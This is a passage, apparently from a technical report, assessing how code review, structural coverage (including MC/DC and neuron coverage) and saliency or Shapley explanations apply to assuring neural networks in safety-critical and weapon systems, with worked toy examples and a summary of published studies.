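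Salay and Czarnecki extended the analysis to 83 methods and calculated how much would remain if engineers lacked either a specification or a readable model. Each method recommended at a given integrity level counted once, and each highly recommended method counted twice. The score for a level is

score = total weight of usable methods ÷ total weight of all methods

The results below are averages over the four levels. Verification here covers reviews and analyses, while testing means running the software.

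| Situation | Verification methods left | Testing methods left |
|---|---|---|
| Readable model, no specification | 50% | 52% |
| Specification, unreadable model | 26% | 97% |

A network such as the robot's seeker has neither a full specification nor readable weights. The study gives no score for this combination, but the two rows set upper limits. A method that fails when either is missing will also fail when both are, so the weighted share of methods that still work is at most 26 percent for verification and 52 percent for testing.

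The scores also suggest that unreadable weights harm review more than a missing specification does. According to Salay and Czarnecki, someone walking through the logic of a readable pedestrian detector could spot errors without a specification, because everyone knows what a pedestrian is. This would help less with weapons, since few reviewers know a particular ship's infrared appearance that well.

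Both studies rest on their authors' judgments about the 2011 edition of the standard. In *Bridging the Gap between ISO 26262 and Machine Learning*, Serna, Diemert and colleagues (2020) started instead from machine-learning research. They surveyed it for techniques that could help meet the standard's requirements and matched those techniques to the phases of development.

Salay and colleagues recommended that the standard state the intent of each technique instead of its details. If the Guide did this, IP-7 might call for evidence that the software performs its intended function and nothing else, without requiring anyone to read code. A program could then propose other evidence, but it would still have to find some that was good enough.

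Salay and Czarnecki proposed two rules that would reduce how much of the system is unreadable. Developers would have to use ordinary programming wherever they could specify a safety requirement completely, and otherwise choose the most readable type of model that could do the job. In their example of a car that must detect pedestrians, nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like, but engineers can specify and program the detection of any obstacle within 10 meters. On the delivery robot, ordinary code could likewise use a range sensor to avoid obstacles during the final approach, leaving only recognition to the network. Engineers could then carry out all four LOR-1 tasks in full on the obstacle-avoidance code.

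## Structural coverage of neural networks

Structural coverage is measured by running a program, unlike code review, which depends on people reading it. A tool records which statements, branches and conditions the tests exercise and reports them as a share of the total. Appendix A of the Implementation Guide has four coverage tasks, and the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities require all four only at LOR-1.

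| Task | What the tests must achieve | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| TP-5 | Statement coverage: every statement runs at least once | LOR-3 to LOR-1 |
| TP-6 | Condition/decision coverage: every condition is true in one test and false in another, and every decision comes out both ways | LOR-2 and LOR-1 |
| TP-7 | Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC): each condition can by itself change the decision's outcome | LOR-1 |
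| TP-8 | An analysis confirming the coverage, including data coupling (values one component takes from another) and control coupling (one component's influence on whether another runs) | LOR-2 and LOR-1 |

Suppose the delivery robot's code steers toward a person only if the recognition score is above 0.8 and the person is less than 50 meters away. Each comparison is a condition, and the two joined by "and" form a decision. The last column below shows what would happen if the programmer had typed "or" by mistake.

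| Test | Score above 0.8 | Under 50 m | Correct code | Code with "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | Steers | Steers |
| 2 | False | False | Does not steer | Does not steer |
| 3 | True | False | Does not steer | Steers |
| 4 | False | True | Does not steer | Steers |

Test 1 alone runs every statement. Tests 1 and 2 together achieve condition/decision coverage, but both pass even with the wrong word in the code. MC/DC requires tests 1, 3 and 4. Only the distance changes between tests 1 and 3, only the score changes between tests 1 and 4, and each change reverses the outcome. Either test 3 or test 4 would expose the mistake. A decision with ten independent conditions needs at least 11 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination takes 1,024.

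### Untested code and unrequested code

Engineers in a safety program use coverage to find code that no test has run and code that no requirement asked for. The second use works only if they write their tests from the requirements. If the robot's code still contained a forgotten maintenance command, no test based on requirements would run it, and the coverage report would list its lines as unexecuted. An engineer would then have to find out why they are there.

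TP-12 requires that every test counted toward structural coverage trace to a requirement, and that engineers resolve each coverage gap by adding a requirement or a test. Writing a test only to run the maintenance command would raise the coverage percentage and hide the problem.

### A two-unit network by hand

A very small network is enough to show what happens to these tasks when the logic is in the weights. Let x₁ and x₂ be the brightness of the left and right halves of an infrared picture. The network has two units and one output:

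h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ − h₂

A positive y steers the robot left and a negative y steers it right, so it turns toward the brighter half. The inference code loops over the units, calculates each sum and replaces it with zero if it is negative. Apart from the loop counter check, the test for a negative sum is the only decision in the code.

The input (1, 0) represents a picture that is bright on the left. The sums are 1 and −1, so the decision has opposite outcomes for the two units, giving h₁ = 1, h₂ = 0 and y = 1. This single test runs every statement and covers both outcomes of the decision. Because the decision contains only one condition, the test also achieves full MC/DC.

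Swapping the two output weights gives y = h₂ − h₁. The same input runs the same statements, so coverage is still 100 percent, but y is now −1 and the robot turns away from the bright half. A tester who had written down the expected answer would notice this. An error is easier to miss if both output weights are +1, so that y = h₁ + h₂. The input (1, 0) still gives 1, and the test passes with full coverage. But (0, 1) also gives 1, so the robot turns left when it should turn right. The coverage report would give the tester no reason to try that second input.

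Coverage of the inference code therefore does not depend on the behavior that matters. In a real image network, almost any picture produces both positive and negative sums. Many software libraries also compute the maximum without a branch, which leaves no decision to cover.

The four tasks are still useful for the ordinary code around the network. They can show that no test covers a missing picture, a corrupted weights file or two people above the threshold at once. A program can keep TP-5 to TP-8 for this code, provided its task table states that the coverage percentages exclude the weights. Otherwise, a review board could mistake "100 percent MC/DC" for a measure of recognition performance.

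The figure also depends on programming style. If the programmer had written the two units separately instead of using a loop, the code would contain two decisions, and (1, 0) would take each only one way. Full coverage would then need another input, such as (0, 1), which would expose the faulty weight. Researchers have built on this idea by counting units instead of lines.

### Measures designed for networks

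Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage in *DeepXplore* (2017). A "neuron" here is a unit, and the measure is

neuron coverage = units whose output exceeds a threshold t for at least one test input ÷ all units

With a threshold of zero, the input (1, 0) covers one of the two hidden units in the small network, or 50 percent, and adding (0, 1) brings coverage to 100 percent. This measure improves on code coverage, but it is easy to construct a fault that it misses. Suppose training had produced h₁ = max(0, x₁ − 3x₂). Both tests would still give the right answers, and together they would still activate both units. But for the input (1, 0.5), both units would output zero and the robot would go straight on, although the left half is twice as bright.

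Results also vary greatly with the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) measured neuron coverage in eight networks using sets of 100 images, after scaling each layer's outputs to between 0 and 1.

| Threshold | Average neuron coverage |
|---|---|
| 0 | 85.6% |
| 0.2 | 22.8% |
| 0.5 | 4.8% |
| 0.75 | 1.2% |

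A contract that asked for 80 percent neuron coverage without fixing the threshold would mean very little.

Ma and colleagues proposed finer measures in DeepGauge (2018), based on where each unit's test outputs fall relative to its lowest and highest outputs on the training data. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) gives the formulas.

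| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| k-multisection neuron coverage | Divide each unit's training range into k equal sections; sections reached ÷ (k × units) |
| Neuron boundary coverage | (Units that exceed their range + units that fall below it) ÷ (2 × units) |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | Units that exceed their range ÷ units |
| Top-k neuron coverage | Units that are ever among the k highest in their layer ÷ units |
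| Top-k neuron patterns | Number of different combinations of top-k units across the layers |

Suppose a unit's outputs ranged from 0 to 10 in training and k is 10. Four test pictures produce outputs of 0.5, 0.7, 4.2 and 12. The first two fall in the same section, so the tests reach two of the ten sections, or 20 percent. The output of 12 is above the range, which gives this unit 50 percent boundary coverage and 100 percent strong activation coverage.

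Sun, Huang and Kroening adapted MC/DC in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Units in one layer take the place of conditions, and a unit in the next layer takes the place of the decision. Under their sign-sign criterion, two test inputs cover a pair of units if

1. the first unit is on for one input and off for the other,
2. every other unit in its layer stays as it was, and
3. the unit in the next layer also changes sign.

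The rest of the family replaces one or both sign changes with a sufficiently large change in value. *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, by Sun, Huang and colleagues, later presented four criteria of this kind. Three of the six people who wrote it were at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, so a defense ministry's own researchers have already taken an interest in the idea.

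In the small network, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 0) cover the pair h₁ and y. The first unit switches off, the second stays off, and y falls from 1 to 0, which counts here as not positive. No two inputs can cover the pair h₂ and y. The second unit is on only when the right half is brighter, which makes y negative. Switching it off while the first unit stays off requires equal brightness, which makes y zero, so y is not positive in either case. Ordinary programs also contain combinations that no test can reach, but an engineer can usually explain why by reading the code. In a large network, it may be hard to tell an impossible pair from one that the testers haven't covered yet.

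The strictest approach is to test every pattern of units that are on and off. A network with 300 such units allows up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many of these can't occur, just as h₁ and h₂ can't both be on, but the rest are still too many to test one by one. The networks that Harel-Canada and colleagues tested had between 478 and 563,210 units. Large conventional programs also have far too many paths to test, which is why engineers settle for MC/DC. It is less clear whether any practical measure for networks is a reasonable substitute.

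### Experiments on coverage and errors

Most of the experiments count adversarial examples as defects. These are inputs altered, often almost imperceptibly, to make the network give a wrong answer. Early work reported that test sets containing them had higher coverage, which seemed to show that coverage indicated good testing.

Li and colleagues disputed this in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), a short paper they called a preliminary exploration. They found adversarial examples throughout the finely divided space that the coverage measures define, but natural images were very sparse there. A search designed to fool the network will therefore find wrong answers almost anywhere, and they argued that earlier studies had probably credited coverage for errors that the search itself had found.

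Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether neuron coverage is related to the success of an attack. They took two standard attack methods and added a term that rewarded spreading activity across more units. They varied the term's weight from 0 to 100,000 to raise coverage by different amounts. This produced 2,095 test sets of 100 pictures each for eight networks, of which four read handwritten digits, two classified small color photographs and two steered a car. They then calculated the correlation between coverage and attack success for every combination of network, attack and four thresholds.

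Only 2 of the 64 correlations were both positive and strong (defined as 0.7 or more), and 33 were negative. On average, the attacks fooled the networks 65 percent of the time with no reward for coverage and 35 percent of the time when that reward had its highest weight.

The extra term explains part of that drop, because requiring an attack to activate more units limits the ways it can fool the network. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that a naturally varied set of pictures with high coverage would find fewer errors, but it does show that coverage is a poor thing to maximize. In one trial, 300 digits were altered to raise coverage by about 40 percent, and the network then read 45 percent of them as an 8. Pictures of an 8 activate more units to begin with, so making other digits look like an 8 was an easy way to raise coverage.

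Yan and colleagues studied retraining with eight small image classifiers and three public datasets. In each of ten rounds, they added the 250 adversarial images that raised coverage the most to the training data, retrained the network and measured its resistance to attack. Coverage rose, but none of the 11 measures of attack and robustness improved steadily with it. They also calculated Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, between those 11 measures and 12 versions of coverage. None of the 132 values was stronger than 0.4 in either direction. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) had already reported the finding in its title.

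This is weaker evidence about test sets than it may appear, because Yan and colleagues measured the coverage of training data and the robustness of the resulting network. A weapon program would want to know whether its tests are likely to have found the network's errors. In a more relevant experiment, they changed a gradient-based attack, which calculates how to alter each pixel, so that it limited any change in coverage. The attack still caused wrong answers almost every time. A network can therefore give many wrong answers without activating anything that earlier tests had left inactive.

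Counting top-k patterns had a different defect, because it was close to counting test pictures. The number of patterns rose almost linearly with the number of pictures, and it made almost no difference whether the pictures were normal or adversarial.

### How far the evidence goes

A weak correlation would not by itself disqualify neuron coverage, because researchers also disagree about whether ordinary code coverage correlates with software quality. Yan and colleagues regard that link as well established, while Harel-Canada and colleagues cite work that found none. But safety engineers also investigate each line of code that the tests don't execute. They can't do the same for a unit in the seeker's network that never activates, because its weights don't show whether a test or a requirement is missing.

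High coverage is no more informative about unwanted behavior. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that a test set may achieve it by sharing the training set's biases. For the bear detector that relied on snow, test pictures of bears in snow would activate the units that respond to snow. Those units would count as covered, so the fault that testers should have found would raise the reported coverage. Of the two uses of coverage in ordinary code, neuron coverage therefore fails more clearly at finding unrequested functions.

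The evidence on missed errors is less complete, mainly because of how researchers define a defect. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) notes that coverage studies have concentrated on adversarial examples and hardly examined other failures. The delivery robot is at least as likely to meet an ordinary stranger in the rain as an image an attacker has altered pixel by pixel. Coverage might conceivably predict errors on ordinary inputs better than errors on adversarial ones. But anyone who wants to use it in place of TP-7 would have to show that, and the experiments so far give little reason to expect it.

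### Newer measures

*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, lists about ten empirical studies of coverage measures and includes a finding that the earlier measures struggled to combine good error detection with sensitivity to the variety of the tests. Yuan and colleagues had tried to improve on them in 2023 with Neural Coverage (NLC), which has no threshold. NLC uses the variance of each unit's outputs, which shows how widely they spread, and the covariance of each pair of units, which shows how far they vary together. It averages the absolute values of these numbers within each layer, then adds the layer averages.

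Kim and colleagues use simple arithmetic to show why the variance of a unit's outputs is awkward as a test requirement. If two tests give a unit the outputs +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so more testing can reduce the score. Yuan and colleagues avoided this by ignoring any test that didn't raise the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. The same four tests score 62.5 if the smaller values come first and 100 if the larger ones do.

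Kim and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by shuffling each test set 20 times, using the same three image networks and two classification datasets as Yuan and colleagues. The highest and lowest scores differed by 0.84 to 4.22 percent on the simpler dataset and by 7.46 to 10.42 percent on the harder one. The last layer contributed more than 89 percent of the total score, so the score shows very little about the rest of the network. The score also has no maximum, so a weapons program could not use it to judge when it had tested enough.

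Their review included a small test with seeded faults, which are mistakes that researchers introduce on purpose, but did not repeat the earlier correlation experiments. They ran two test sets on 101 faulty versions of a network, one of normal pictures and one of slightly altered pictures that left the network's answers unchanged. The normal set detected 44 of the faulty versions and the altered set detected 46. Yuan and colleagues had assumed that the normal pictures were the stronger test. The difference is too small to show that altered pictures are better, but it casts doubt on that assumption. Kim and colleagues recommend using seeded faults to compare coverage measures while no good collection of real faults exists. A weapon program could do the same before accepting any measure, for instance by training one network with mislabeled vehicles and checking whether tests that score well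 on the measure reveal the fault.

### Generating tests and flagging unusual inputs

Harel-Canada and colleagues say they do not consider neuron coverage useless, and its defenders can point to results from test generation. DeepXplore alters pictures both to activate more units and to make several similar networks disagree. Where they disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so nobody has to label each picture. DeepXplore exposed thousands of errors in 15 networks, including cases in which a self-driving car would have hit a guard rail. These results are useful to a developer, even if Li and colleagues are right that they come mostly from the search for disagreement.

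Yan and colleagues compared DeepHunter, a tool that uses coverage to guide its search, with a gradient-based attack, generating 1,000 pictures per network with each. The networks misclassified 62 to 94 percent of DeepHunter's pictures and 89 to 100 percent of the attack's, which had much smaller changes to the pixels. DeepHunter's changes may be more relevant to a weapon, though, because it rotates and blurs pictures and alters their brightness and contrast, all of which can happen with a moving camera. Retraining on coverage-guided pictures improved accuracy on DeepHunter's pictures by 1.1 to 6.9 percentage points for seven of the eight networks, but it gave almost no protection against the gradient-based attack. A developer could apply the same rotations and blurs without measuring coverage, and this comparison doesn't show how much the coverage guidance adds.

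The internal values can also help to identify unusual inputs. If a picture drives many units outside their training range, it probably differs from the training data in some way, and a run-time monitor could reject it. Another method, surprise adequacy, compares the whole set of unit outputs with those from training. In one version, as Yan and colleagues define it, the score is

surprise = distance to the nearest training example of the predicted class ÷ distance to the nearest example of any other class

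If the seeker labels a picture "recipient", and the picture's unit outputs are at a distance of 6 from those of the nearest recipient and 4 from those of the nearest stranger, the score is 6/4 = 1.5. A score above 1 means the picture resembles another class more closely than the one the network chose, which is a good reason for a person to look at it.

In this use, high boundary coverage can be a warning sign, even though a tester measuring thoroughness would want it. If ordinary pictures from the weapon's intended conditions produce high coverage, the training data may not represent those conditions, and more testing of the same kind will not fix that.

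These measures take little effort to calculate. DNNCov, a tool presented in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022), calculates neuron coverage, the DeepGauge measures and a version of MC/DC and writes a report. This creates a risk that a program could attach such a report to TP-7 and mark the task complete. Some of the measures largely repeat one another, so several high percentages in a report would be weaker evidence than they appear. Yan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between boundary coverage and strong activation coverage.

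Generated pictures must also satisfy TP-12 to count as safety tests. A picture darkened to imitate dusk can trace to a robustness requirement for dusk, but one distorted only to activate an idle unit has no requirement to trace to. It may also have no correct answer. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that DeepXplore and a similar tool had turned many driving scenes completely white and kept the original steering angles as their labels.

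## Explanations of model outputs as a substitute for code review

Nobody can explain a network's weights to colleagues the way a programmer can explain code. One proposal is to replace code review with software that explains the network's decisions by showing which parts of each input influenced them most. If the delivery robot's seeker picks out a man at a bus stop, a map of these influences that highlights his profile suggests the network responded to the right thing, while one that highlights the bus shelter suggests it did not.

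The proposal has an encouraging precedent. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers in 2016 used an explanation method called LIME to show that an image network was identifying wolves by the snow behind them, which is the same kind of fault the bear detector had.

### Four uses of an explanation

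The word "explanation" covers four things, and each needs different evidence that it works.

| Use | Who relies on it | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation for an operator | The person who can stop or approve an action | It helps that person reject wrong decisions in the time available |
| Debugging aid | The developer | It leads to some real faults; a false lead costs only time |
| Evidence for approval | The review board | It supports a claim about decisions that nobody has examined |
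| Readable model | Any reviewer | The reviewer can predict the model's behavior from its rules |

Replacing IP-7, the code-level review, with explanations of model outputs means using those explanations as evidence for approval. Most of the research on explanations was meant for other uses. The National Academies describe explanations as "data debuggers" for finding and repairing spurious correlations, and say that, like most debuggers, they are labor-intensive.

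DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran an explainable AI program from 2017 to 2021 that was mainly for operators. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* that it aimed at systems end users could understand and "appropriately" trust. Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, listed the questions a user should be able to answer, including why the system did something, when it fails and how to correct an error. The list does not include whether the system does anything that nobody asked for, which a review board would also need to know. The program produced a public toolkit of code, papers and lessons learned that testers can apply to their own networks.

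On the delivery robot, an explanation for an operator would have no reader, because nobody confirms the seeker's choice during the final approach.

### Two methods worked by hand

Take an invented network that scores how well a radar picture matches a tank. Its three inputs, each between 0 and 1, are the strength of the vehicle's echo (v), the depth of its radar shadow (s) and the strength of the clutter (c), meaning echoes from the ground around it. The network has two units:

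h₁ = max(0, 2v + 4c − 2)

h₂ = max(0, s − 2c)

score = h₁ + h₂

For a picture with all three inputs at 1, h₁ is 4. The sum inside h₂ is −1, so h₂ is 0 and the score is 4.

A gradient saliency map gives, for each input, the rate at which the score changes when that input changes slightly. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, write it as

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

where x is the input and S is the score. The software works backward from the score:

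1. It finds the units that are on. Here only h₁ is on.
2. It ignores the units that are off, because a slight change in the input leaves them at zero.
3. For each input, it multiplies the weights along every path through the active units and adds up the results.

This gives 2 for the vehicle, 0 for the shadow and 4 for the clutter. As a check, lowering the clutter from 1 to 0.99 lowers the score from 4 to 3.96. On a real picture, the software does this for every pixel and shows larger values as brighter spots.

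The result holds only for small changes. Removing the clutter altogether would lower the score to 1, rather than the 0 that a slope of 4 suggests, because h₂ would switch on.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. To apply them here, the software starts from a blank picture with all inputs at 0, adds the features one at a time, and records how much each one changes the score. It repeats this for every possible order and averages each feature's changes.

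| Order of adding | Vehicle | Shadow | Clutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, shadow, clutter | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Vehicle, clutter, shadow | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Shadow, vehicle, clutter | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Shadow, clutter, vehicle | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Clutter, vehicle, shadow | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Clutter, shadow, vehicle | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The averages add up to 4, the difference between the scores for the full picture and the blank one. Clutter accounts for 2.5 of the 4 points, so an engineer would have good reason to suspect that this network relies more on the ground than on the tank.

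The methods give different values for the shadow, although both calculations are correct. The gradient is 0 because a slightly different shadow would not change this score. The Shapley value is 0.5 because the shadow changes the score in some incomplete versions of the picture. A contract that required "an explanation" without naming the method would let the developer choose the more flattering one.

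Shapley values are also slow to compute exactly. The number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature, from eight for three features to more than a million for 20, so tools such as SHAP approximate the values. Someone must also decide what "removing" a feature means. Removing the ground's echo from a radar picture of a vehicle, for example, produces a picture that may never occur in practice, and the network's score for it may mean little.

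### The argument for substitution

A file of explanations could replace a code review if three premises hold:

1. Each explanation is faithful to the network, so that it reflects what the weights actually do.
2. Reviewers draw correct conclusions from the explanations.
3. The decisions that reviewers see explained are representative of the decisions they don't see.

An ordinary code review relies on versions of all three. Source code is faithful to what the program does almost by definition, apart from compiler errors. Reviewers miss faults in it, but a line of code applies to every input that reaches it, so reading the line covers cases that nobody has tested.

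### Whether explanations are faithful

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps are faithful to the trained network. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers one layer after another, starting at the output, and compared the new maps with the originals. A faithful map should change a great deal, because randomizing the weights destroys what the network learned. They used a large photograph classifier and smaller networks for handwritten digits and clothing.

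Plain gradient maps changed when layers were randomized, and so did maps from Grad-CAM, a method that works from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same maps however many layers were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, also produced maps that did not change. In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks to memorize them. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a digit, although the network had learned nothing general about digits.

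Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using a network. A reviewer who saw the recipient's profile outlined might therefore learn only that the picture contained a profile. With two other methods, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. The signs of the maps' values no longer matched the originals, but a reviewer would not have found the problem by looking at the maps.

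*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results of the 2018 test depend on the task. Guided backpropagation passed when the pictures contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. Its maps highlighted the relevant object and differed visibly from those of a random network. Failing the 2018 test is therefore not conclusive evidence against a method, though a weapons program would still need a reason to trust a method that had failed it.

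Newer networks have the explanation built into their design. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents HiT, an image classifier designed so that people can see how much each patch of a picture contributes to the output. HiT's maps of these contributions changed greatly when the researchers randomized its weights, and they concluded that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The test can't show that, because a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong region.

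Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues ran a more demanding test with a known right answer. They trained some networks on pictures with an artificial cue, such as a hospital tag that appeared on the X-rays of only one age group, and others on clean pictures. They then pasted the tag into pictures and scored how closely each gradient map matched an ideal map that marked only the tag, with higher scores for closer matches.

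| Pictures | Network that relies on the tag | Network that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The maps highlight the tag almost as strongly when the network ignores it as when the network uses it, and on the dog pictures slightly more strongly. This may be partly because the tag is conspicuous and has sharp edges. Guided backpropagation separated the two kinds of network better on the X-rays (0.81 against 0.61 for hands), even though it failed the earlier randomization test. No single check seems enough to choose the method a weapon program should use.

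Explaining the network unit by unit would be closer to reading code. Feature visualization attempts this by generating a picture that makes a chosen unit respond as strongly as possible. If the picture looks like a gun barrel, the unit presumably detects gun barrels. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network processes such pictures the way it processes photographs. They compared the activity that generated pictures and photographs produced throughout an image classifier, using a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activity for a generated picture of a cat was roughly as unlike the activity for cat photographs as the activity for a pizza photograph would be. The similarity rose only in the last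 third.

There is a proven limit to what an engineer can learn about a unit from the pictures that produce its lowest and highest outputs. If the output ranges from 0 to 1 and the engineer knows exactly which pictures produce those two extremes, guessing 0.5 for any other picture will be wrong by at most 0.5. For neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the two pictures guarantees a smaller worst-case error. Two units can agree at both extremes and behave very differently in between, where most pictures from a weapon's camera would fall. Stronger assumptions about the network could in principle help, but even knowing that the unit's function is convex is not enough.

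Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualization for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim about it. They also show that a network's builder can make its visualizations misleading, so they advise against using visualizations to audit someone else's model.

### What reviewers conclude

Even a faithful explanation is of little use if people misread it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues gave 200 people a dog-breed classifier and asked how likely they would be to recommend it for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Some participants saw a sound network, while others saw one that relied on an artificial cue. Only some received a warning about possible cues. The table gives the median ratings for the defective network.

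| Explanation shown | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad (an averaged gradient map) | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV (importance of named concepts) | 3 | 2 |

Explanations lowered people's ratings of the defective network, but without a warning, no group clearly rejected it. With a warning, only the group using TCAV clearly rejected it, and TCAV requires someone to name the suspicious concept before the test. The group that saw influential training pictures also gave the sound network a median rating of 3, so its ratings did not distinguish the sound network from the defective one.

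Heat maps may fall short because they are vague, and exact rules might do better. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023), a study done at MIT Lincoln Laboratory with Pentagon funding, tested how well people could judge what such rules allow. It showed 62 people rules for a robot team playing capture the flag on a grid. The rules were in signal temporal logic, which states what must be true during given periods, such as staying out of a square for the first ten steps, and were shown as formulas, English text or decision trees. For each of 30 cases, participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, whether some such plan could lose, or whether no plan could obey them.

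Participants judged correctly whether a rule set was valid 45 percent of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the rule sets in the pool were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 percent on average. The format made no significant difference. People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were about equally confident whether right or wrong.

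The direction of the participants' errors is more worrying for a safety board than their average accuracy. They tended to approve rules, so they were usually right about valid ones and usually wrong about ones that allowed their side to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it. A reviewer reading a file of explanations could easily make the same mistake and accept the network after seeing several sensible-looking maps.

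Siu and colleagues decline to apply their figures directly to real systems. Their participants were new to the task, had little at stake and worked alone, while weapon reviewers have training and colleagues who can disagree with them. The study tested written rules, not saliency maps. It is most relevant to the advice to choose a readable model, because it shows that a model with short, exact rules may still be hard to check.

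A follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tried to make reviewers more careful. It divided 55 people into three groups. Two groups had to draw three winning routes before calling a set of rules valid, or one losing route before calling it invalid. One of those two groups also had software that rejected any route that broke the rules. Overall accuracy was 65 percent on a test with only two possible answers, and the groups did not differ significantly. This is disappointing, because requiring reviewers to produce worked examples seems a sensible precaution.

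Some evidence is more favorable. Researchers in the DARPA program tested a structured procedure for assessing an AI's decisions, modeled on the military after-action review. People who followed it found more flaws in the AI's reasoning than people who did not, and a larger share of the flaws they reported were real. The procedure reviewers follow may therefore matter as much as the type of explanation they receive.

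A review by MIT Lincoln Laboratory found that only 126 of 18,254 papers on explainable AI, or 0.7 percent, had validated their methods with people. The other methods may still work, but a weapons program that adopted one would usually have to run its own trial.

### From explained decisions to the rest

The small radar network shows that an explanation of one output may not apply to the next. Suppose the vehicle's echo falls to 0.5 and the clutter to 0.1, while the shadow stays at 1. Then h₁ is off and h₂ is on, and the gradients become 0 for the vehicle, 1 for the shadow and −2 for the clutter. An engineer who had seen only the first explanation would wrongly expect the shadow to be irrelevant and more clutter to raise the score.

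Pictures can activate this network's units in three patterns, not counting the one with every unit off, and an engineer could examine all three. A network with hundreds of units may have far too many patterns to examine. Many patterns will have similar gradients, so a well-chosen sample could still be informative, but like a set of test pictures, it may omit the condition that matters.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues reproduced that situation by applying the explanation methods to pictures without the tag. They compared the maps from networks that relied on the tag with maps from sound networks, and concluded that the methods could not reliably reveal the defect. For hand X-rays, the gradient maps had a similarity of 0.37, which is weak by the researchers' own rule of thumb, so the defect did change the maps to some extent. But a reviewer normally has no sound version of the network to compare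 against, and a map cannot highlight a tag that isn't in the picture.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) presents a more optimistic view of such traces. It proposes a score for comparing how well different types of explanation detect unknown cues, and its full title states that some "may be effective". Software that searched many explanations for such traces might find faults that people miss. It would have to find the defects in networks where they are already known before a board could rely on it.

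How well the methods work also depends on the kind of cue. Besides tags, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues used stripes and a blurred background, and the methods struggled to reveal reliance on the blur even when the researchers knew about it. Ground clutter in a radar picture is probably more like the blur than the tag, since it surrounds the vehicle and a reviewer expects to see it. Dividing the picture into vehicle, shadow and clutter, as in the Shapley example, helps because it makes the clutter a named feature. But someone has to suspect the clutter before drawing that boundary, and the method would not separate one unusual patch of ground from the rest.

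### Direct tests of a suspected cue

Once engineers suspect a particular cue, they can often test it without an explanation. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues needed to know which of their networks really relied on the tag, and they did not use saliency maps to find out. They took pictures without the tag that the network had not assigned to the tag's class, added the tag, and counted how many moved into that class:

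spurious score = pictures that move into the cue's class ÷ all pictures tested

A network counted as relying on the cue if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and class.

A radar program could do the same by placing other vehicles on the ground from its tank pictures. If the network then classified 300 of 1,000 trucks as tanks, the score would be 0.3. This measures the network's decisions directly, and an engineer can trace it to a robustness requirement such as "changing the ground does not change the classification". The research thresholds would not serve as safety limits, because a score of 0.09 counted as normal in the experiment but would mean here that the ground caused the network to classify 90 of the 1,000 trucks as targets. The composite pictures would also have to be realistic, or the network might react to the joins between vehicle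 and ground.

The National Academies note that developers who anticipate a spurious correlation can also design the training data to break it. Finding unanticipated ones remains an open problem, and the Academies list practical methods for preventing or detecting them as a research gap. Explanations are most useful for this search, because an unexpected bright patch on a map can suggest a cue to test. Following a false lead takes some time but does not put a false claim into the safety file.

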